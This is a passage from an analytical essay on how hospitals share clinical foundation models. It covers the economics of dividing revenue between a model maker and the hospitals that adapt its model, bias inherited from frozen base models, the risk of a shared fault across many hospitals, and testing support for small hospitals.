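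Now suppose the maker has all the bargaining power and can simply announce *d*. Putting *x* and *y* into its profit gives

*d*²/(4*c*₀) + *d*(1 − *d*)/(2*c*₁)

The first term comes from the maker's own work and the second is its cut of the adapter's. If the maker keeps everything (*d* = 1), the second term is zero, because the adapter has no reason to do anything. Suppose it then gives up a small share, *e*. It loses about *e*/(2*c*₀) on its own work and gains about *e*/(2*c*₁) from the adapter's. The gain is larger only if *c*₁ is below *c*₀, in other words if the adapter can improve the model more cheaply than the maker can. In that case the maker's best share is

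*d* = *c*₀/(2*c*₀ − *c*₁)

Otherwise it keeps everything. Even when adaptation costs almost nothing, the formula never gives an all-powerful maker less than half.

Suppose *c*₀ is 2, *c*₁ is 1, and one unit of revenue is worth $1.2 million. The maker earns the most profit by keeping two-thirds of the revenue. Total revenue is then $400,000, the maker's profit is $200,000 and the adapter's is $100,000. If the maker kept all the revenue, the total would fall to $300,000 and its profit to $150,000. Giving the adapter a third therefore earns the maker an extra $50,000.

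The next table shows the maker's share under different bargaining arrangements. In the middle column, the two sides choose the split that maximises their combined profit.

| Adapter's cost relative to the maker's (*c*₁/*c*₀) | Maker decides | Highest combined profit | Adapter decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
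| 4 | 100% | 80% | 43% |

Who controls the shared model affects how the gains are divided at least as much as costs do. When both sides are equally efficient, the maker's share can range from none to all, depending on who decides.

Many hospitals would adapt a shared model, which strengthens the maker's bargaining position. The maker's work on *x* raises revenue at every hospital, whereas each hospital's *y* raises only its own. With *n* identical hospitals that all get the same split, the steps above imply that a maker with all the bargaining power leaves them a share only if *c*₁ is below *c*₀/*n*. With 50 hospitals, adaptation would have to cost less than one-fiftieth as much as improving the shared model.

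Few makers have all the bargaining power, because a hospital can use something else. Laufer and colleagues allow for this by including a payoff for each side if talks fail, though they usually set it to zero. Suppose *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1, again with $1.2 million per unit, and a bespoke model would bring the hospital a profit of $50,000. The maker must then leave the hospital about 9% of the revenue instead of nothing. Cheap coding agents that can build a decent gradient boosting model therefore help even the hospitals that never use them, because they improve the alternative to a deal.

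### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

In the quadratic case, every adapter with a positive share does some work, because the first small improvement costs almost nothing. Real hospitals face fixed costs before they get any benefit, so Laufer and colleagues also analyze how an adapter behaves under more general costs, once it knows the quality of the maker's model and the proposed revenue split. In most cases, the adapter's decision depends on whether its share of the revenue from the unchanged model exceeds its fixed cost, and whether a little extra work would add more to its share than it costs.

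| Share covers the fixed cost? | Does a little extra work pay? | What the adapter does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes: improves the model and uses it |
| Yes | No | Free-rides: uses the model unchanged |
| No | Yes | Contributes if enough extra work makes the whole project profitable, and otherwise abstains |
| No | No | Abstains |

A hospital's fixed cost includes preparing its records and validating the model. Suppose this cost is $250,000 and the hospital's share of the gains from the unchanged model is $300,000, so it will use the model. If another $30,000 of continued pretraining would add $60,000 to its share, the hospital contributes. If it would add only $10,000, the hospital free-rides. If its share from the unchanged model were $200,000 instead, the $60,000 improvement would still exceed its $30,000 cost, but the hospital would lose $20,000 overall, so it would abstain.

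"Free-rider" is a harsh term for a hospital that has spent $250,000, and it fits Curiosity's members particularly badly. Epic designed Curiosity to make predictions without task-specific training, so most members will probably use it unchanged. They would count as free-riders in the game, even though the model could not exist without their records.

### What the game leaves out

Revenue is the only benefit in the game, and a better prediction may not bring a hospital any. If a readmission score leads to a phone call that keeps a patient at home, the patient gains and the insurer may save money, but a hospital that is paid for each stay loses revenue. Neither player would invest in a tool that had great medical value but produced no revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of social welfare would have to include consumers and other people the technology affects, and they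 leave this for later work.

The game also leaves out makers with motives other than profit. Under the formula *x* = *d*/(2*c*₀), a maker whose share is zero invests nothing. Yet Stanford's researchers trained CLMBR-T-base and released it without taking a share of anybody's revenue. Universities get grants, publications and collaborators from such work, and a health service can pay for a model out of taxes. Hospitals benefit as long as the funding lasts, but they have no assurance of a next version.

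The most serious omission for Curiosity is that hospitals give the maker data as well as money, and they give the data first. More records make it cheaper for the maker to improve the model, which lowers *c*₀. In the earlier example, *c*₀ was 2, *c*₁ was 1 and the maker set the terms. If the hospital's records cut *c*₀ to 1.2, the maker's best share rises from 67% to 86%. Its profit grows from $200,000 to $257,000, while the hospital's falls from $100,000 to $67,000. The model is better and revenue is higher, but sharing its records leaves the hospital worse off because the maker now needs its adaptation work less.

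The result depends on a maker with complete power, but it shows why timing matters. In the game, the two sides agree on the split before anyone invests, whereas Cosmos members contributed their records years before Epic offered a finished product. Fierce Healthcare's account of the August meeting mentions no price for that product. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side has already invested when the terms are discussed. Hospitals would be in a stronger position if the council that governs Cosmos settled the price, the notice period for updates and the right to keep an old version before the March 2027 release. Their main threat would be to stop sending new records, but this would affect Epic only gradually because the model has already been trained on the old ones.

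## What institutions that cannot pretrain lose

Few hospitals could train their own base model if they disliked Epic's terms. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study that institutions without the resources for continued pretraining may not get its benefits. They also limit their claim about saving data and computing to institutions equipped to pretrain. Continued pretraining gave the Stanford model its best results in Toronto and Boston, so a hospital that cannot do it gets a weaker model than the one the study recommends.

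### Four levels of capability

Hospitals differ in how much of a model they can change.

| Level | What the hospital needs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Tens of millions of recorded events, chips, and engineers who can run the training | Everything, including the vocabulary and the choice of patients |
| Continued pretraining | The model's weights, similar engineers, and fewer records | The model's parameters |
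| Task heads only | Records in the model's format, labels, and an analyst who can fit a regression | The outcome, the labels and the alert threshold |
| Finished predictions only | A vendor's software | Usually just the alert threshold |

A hospital that continues pretraining a shared model instead of pretraining its own loses almost no accuracy, since the adapted Stanford model matched the local base models at both sites. But it loses control of the vocabulary, because the adapted model keeps the original list of codes and still cannot use local codes outside it. If a hospital's rare-disease clinic records its results under its own codes, the model will never process them, however long the hospital trains it.

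The hospital also has no say in whose records the model was pretrained on. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that healthcare algorithms draw disproportionately on a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York. Several of the published base models were trained on records from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and Columbia, which are in those states. Epic's Cosmos is much broader, but a hospital that uses another vendor's software contributes no records to it.

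A hospital that can only fit task heads loses about 0.02 of AUROC, judging by the 2024 study, but the loss can be larger. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, froze a base model pretrained at Stanford and fitted heads to it at Columbia. It consistently scored below the same design pretrained at Columbia and below conventional models trained on Columbia's labels. Columbia's patients averaged 118.4 distinct events a year and Stanford's only 28.6, so the model had to summarise much denser records than it had learned from. The test covered one imported model at one site, but it shows that a frozen imported model does not always match a site-specific one, although it roughly did in Toronto and Boston.

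This hospital has a fallback if the result is poor, because an analyst who can fit a task head can also fit a gradient boosting model to code counts and keep whichever model does better on local patients.

The smallest hospitals lose little by being unable to continue pretraining, because they have too little data to benefit from it. In the 2024 study, continued pretraining added almost nothing when a site had fewer than about 2 million recorded events. A hospital with 25 beds, a third of them occupied, and an average stay of four days admits about 760 patients a year. It would need more than four years to collect 2 million events at Boston's 620 events per patient, and more than 40 years at SickKids' 60. Free chips and a free engineer would not fix this shortage of data. The hospitals that lose most at this step are probably medium-sized ones with plenty of records and nobody to run the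 training.

Institutions that receive only finished predictions lose the most. A hospital that has only a vendor's readmission score cannot change which outcome the model predicts, for example to readmissions that a phone call might prevent, and cannot refit the model when its patients change.

A hospital that receives only a model's final scores also cannot look inside the model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, fitted simple heads to the frozen output of CheXzero, a base model for chest X-rays. The heads identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78, although nobody had trained the model to recognise these groups. Any hospital with the weights and an analyst could repeat this check. A hospital with only the scores can compare them with patient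 outcomes if it has the staff, but it cannot find out why they are wrong. Its bargaining position is also weak, because its only alternatives are another vendor or no model.

### Which hospitals are at which level

The main US survey of hospital technology covers where hospitals' predictive models came from and whether anyone tested them locally, but not whether hospitals can pretrain a model. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems. The next table breaks the results down by hospital type, and its last three columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually remote.

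| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Has self-developed models | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all models for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 55% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 44% | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 52% | 74% | 60% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 90% | 56% | 80% | 64% |
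| Customer of another vendor | 50% | 38% | 52% | 45% |

About 9% of independent hospitals and 47% of system members have a predictive model they call self-developed (the first two columns multiplied). The number that could pretrain a base model must be far smaller. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), "self-developed" most likely means the hospital modified a commercial product, for example by writing its own prompts. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI had ready-made models from the vendor of their record system.

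In Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 survey, 69% of 2,203 hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. The 2025 survey also counted models outside the record system, and the researchers treated "don't know" as not using AI, so the 69% does not show a fall from the earlier 71%. After adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics, system members were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI. Among users, they were 43 points more likely to have self-developed models.

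Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but the survey found no significant difference for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that generative tools seem less risky to hospitals and depend less on well-structured records. Small hospitals can evidently adopt AI quickly when it arrives ready to use, but software that drafts notes does not identify which patients they should phone.

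Many hospitals do not test the predictive models they use. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a 2025 *Health Affairs* study based on a 2023 survey of about 2,400 hospitals. Among those with predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias. Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, which the researchers attribute to building and testing requiring similar skills. Paige Nong, who led the study, said in a University of Minnesota release that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

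In 2024, about 22% of all independent hospitals and about 21% of system members used predictive AI without having tested most of their models for accuracy. But 65% of system members had tested most of their models, compared with 15% of independent hospitals.

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* tested language models on records from South Asia and found that they could be unreliable off the shelf because their training data did not represent those patients. Fine-tuning on local records, under expert supervision, consistently improved results within the same clinical setting. According to the paper, full pretraining is infeasible for many providers there because it requires expensive computers and local data are often too sparse. These providers need to adapt a shared model more than well-funded American hospitals do, because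 its training data represent their patients less well, but they are less likely to have the staff to do it.

### Bias that a task head inherits

A frozen base model turns each record into a single list of numbers that every task uses. If two patients get nearly identical lists, every task head will give them nearly identical risks, even if one has early disease and the other is well. Training the heads on more labels cannot restore the lost distinction. For example, a base model trained on few young patients may represent young patients poorly, and each hospital that builds on it will have the same weakness.

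*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two base models pretrained on eye photographs from different groups of people. In one group, 28% were under 40 and 4% were over 70; in the other, the shares were 1.5% and 52%. Overall, the two models detected diabetic eye disease about equally well. But with simple heads fitted to each, the model pretrained on the younger group had an AUROC 0.073 higher for young patients and 0.047 lower for old ones. A hospital that compared only the overall scores would have had no reason to prefer either model, whatever the age of its patients.

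Overall accuracy was also reassuring in Yang and colleagues' X-ray study. CheXzero matched or beat radiologists at detecting several conditions, but it was more likely to miss disease in women, in patients aged 18 to 40 and in Black patients. These gaps were larger than the radiologists', and similar gaps appeared in data from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In the Spanish data, the rate of missed disease differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Some of the gap between age groups might appear with almost any model that uses one threshold for everybody, because disease is less common and often less advanced in younger patients. A hospital that knew about that part of the gap could correct it by changing thresholds.

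Base models can also be fairer than bespoke ones. Jeanselme and colleagues ranked six base models and the best conventional model on how evenly they performed across race, sex and use of healthcare, and all six base models came out ahead at both Columbia and Boston. The researchers advise caution because the records often lacked the information needed to assign patients to groups. More importantly here, they had pretrained each base model on the hospital's own patients, so the result applies to hospitals that can pretrain and provides little evidence about the fairness of an imported model.

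Sharing a base model may make bias easier to find. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* describes RayDINO, a frozen X-ray model with a small adapter for each task. Because every task uses the same frozen model, researchers can audit it once, and any bias in the labels stays in the adapters. RayDINO improved results for the worst-served groups by age and sex, and it transferred well from American to Brazilian patients.

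Local refitting can remove some bias without any pretraining. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that the US Medicare agency's readmission model performed poorly when researchers applied it unchanged in Maryland and Florida. Retraining it on local data made it more accurate and reduced the differences between groups. That model is conventional and has no frozen base, so refitting could change all of it.

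Bias in the pretraining records is harder to correct. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains that it enters through what staff record, how they code it, which tests they order and how the hospital bills, and that these effects are difficult to separate. Researchers have studied fairness methods mostly for individual tasks and much less for pretraining. A hospital that can only fit heads therefore has few methods for the bias it inherits from the base model, though it has methods for the bias it introduces itself.

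### One fault in many hospitals

Suppose a patient goes to three hospitals, and each hospital's model misses 20% of cases. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all three miss the patient is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the hospitals share one model that makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by a base rate. If the base rate is the 0.8% expected from unrelated mistakes, the ratio here is 25.

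The researchers found that systems trained on the same data often failed the same people. To their surprise, systems built on the same base model did not always do so. The base models they tested were general ones for images and text, so it remains unclear how often hospitals that adapt one medical model would make the same errors. Heads fitted to different patients might vary enough to prevent shared errors, but hospitals that receive finished predictions would not have this variation.

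Epic's conventional models are the best large-scale example of finished predictions in use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies by outside researchers.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
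| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis model scored below Epic's reported range at all 11 sites that tested it, so the problem was not specific to one hospital. But its AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, so a hospital could not have inferred its own result from a neighbour's. The deterioration model, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, did about as well in outside tests as Epic had reported, so shared models do not always underperform.

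Sharing a model changes the pattern of failures more than the average number. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 5% chance per year of a serious fault in its model. With separate models, about five hospitals have a fault each year. With a single shared model, all 100 have a fault in about five years out of 100, and none do in the rest. The average is the same, but when every hospital has the fault at once, no unaffected neighbour can take over or notice a difference. The maker has to find and fix a shared fault only once, but this helps only if somebody is testing the model. If every hospital assumes another has tested it, a fault could go undetected for years.

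Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved the stronger claim that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. They had in mind employers and lenders who screen applicants. The result carries over poorly to hospitals, because one hospital's decision to phone a patient does not remove that patient from another hospital's list.

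*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the common objections to using one algorithm everywhere fail and that the others are not decisive. It questions whether a single algorithm makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. It treats an objection about information as more compelling, and that one does apply to hospitals. A patient who moves to a second hospital gets something like a second opinion if it uses a different model, but learns little more if it uses the same one.

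### Worse off, or further behind

A small hospital can lose from sharing in two ways. Its patients may do worse than they would have without the shared model, which is an absolute loss. Or its patients may do better than before while the hospital gains less than large hospitals and falls further behind them, which is a relative loss. These call for different responses, because withholding shared models would prevent an absolute loss but worsen a relative one.

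Without a shared model, many small hospitals would realistically have no model at all. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals and 63% of independent hospitals had no predictive AI in their record systems. These hospitals could gain the most from sharing, because outside models beat local ones in the tests on intensive-care stays when records were scarce.

Having a model is not always better than having none. In a study of seven hospitals that Patel and colleagues include, Epic's deterioration index at one threshold caught half of the patients who later deteriorated, but only 6% of its alerts were correct. Staff would answer about 17 alerts for each real case. That could be worthwhile on a ward with a rapid response team, but in a rural hospital with two nurses on duty at night, it could take them away from patients who need them more. A higher threshold reduced the number to about seven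 alerts per real case but caught only 24% of the patients who deteriorated.

The clearest way for a hospital to end up worse off than before is to replace a tool that works. Columbia's predictions would have become less accurate if it had replaced its custom models with Stanford's frozen one. A small hospital could make the same mistake by replacing a good simple score that its staff understand.

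In the survey, independent hospitals mostly trail system members rather than doing worse than before. Between 2023 and 2024, the use of predictive AI rose from 31% to 37% among independent hospitals and from 81% to 86% among system members, so the gap stayed at about 50 points. The gap in testing widened. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% for system members and fell from 44% to 41% for independents, though the drop among independents may be noise.

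When hospitals compete, one that falls behind the others can end up worse off than it was before. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns executives of rising competitive pressure. For example, if an insurer pays hospitals based on how their readmission rates compare, a hospital whose rate stays the same will lose money as the others improve, and may then have to cut services. Where hospitals do not compete for money, staff or patients, a wider gap is unfair but does not in itself harm patients at the hospital that is behind.

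### Refining and testing for small hospitals

A network of small hospitals could share one engineer who can run pretraining. In the 2024 study, continued pretraining on a tenth of the Boston records, or about 18 million events, gave half of the improvement from the full dataset. Five years of admissions at the 25-bed hospital would supply about 2.4 million events at Boston's density, so eight such hospitals could reach 18 million by pooling their records. At SickKids' density, it would take about 80 hospitals. Pooled records from many sites may help less than the same number from one site, but small rural hospitals probably resemble one another more than they resemble Stanford.

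The obstacles are getting permission to pool the records and translating them. Members would gain accuracy and could choose which outcomes to predict, a choice a vendor would not give them. They would still have to accept the shared model's vocabulary.

A vendor could refine the model more cheaply, because it already has the weights and the records in its own format. Epic sells its conventional models either unchanged or localised with the hospital's data. Refinement by the vendor would restore much of the lost accuracy, but the hospital would be no less dependent on the vendor. The vendor would also be judging its own work unless someone else tested the result, and customers of smaller vendors might not be offered a refined model at all. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 91% of hospitals using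 one small vendor's system had no generative AI in it and no plans to add any within a year, compared with 24% of Epic's customers.

*Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that the $50 billion U.S. federal Rural Health Transformation Program will bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that such tools improve access to care or health there. If a hospital spends its share of the money on subscriptions, it stays at the lowest level of capability and will need more money when the subscriptions end. If it instead translates its records into a common format and hires an analyst, it can fit heads to any shared model, test what it buys and change vendors more easily.

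Everson and colleagues count 4,376 general hospitals outside the federal system, about 30% of them critical access hospitals. At the $150,000 per site assumed in the earlier break-even example, translating the records of all 1,300 or so critical access hospitals would cost about $195 million, or 0.4% of the programme's budget. The harder part would be finding analysts to do the work.

Small hospitals also need shared testing, because they have too few patients to test a model on their own. If 6.6% of admissions involved sepsis, as in Michigan, the 25-bed hospital would see about 50 cases a year. It would need two years to collect the 100 cases required to bring the margin of error on a detection rate down to 8 percentage points. At Boston's rate of severe low sodium, collecting 100 cases would take about 15 years. A body that tested models across many small hospitals could collect enough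 cases in months.

Pooled testing can hide differences between hospitals. In the sepsis results, a hospital could not tell from the average AUROC of 0.65 whether its own figure was 0.54 or 0.72. A testing body would therefore have to publish results for each type of hospital and help members run at least a basic local check, such as comparing predicted with actual rates. If it tested mainly at large academic centres, its approval could mislead the hospitals that rely on it most.

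More of these bodies have been proposed than built. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for a national network of laboratories to check healthcare AI, and suggest that hospitals may one day need certified weights before they can deploy a model. The *Health Affairs* researchers want more disclosure from developers about their models and targeted help for hospitals that lack the capacity to evaluate them. The Health AI Partnership, which helps healthcare organisations adopt AI, runs a network of participating sites. In October 2026, Richwine and colleagues still described such efforts as under way. They think focused support could help small hospitals adopt AI "should the tools prove valuable".
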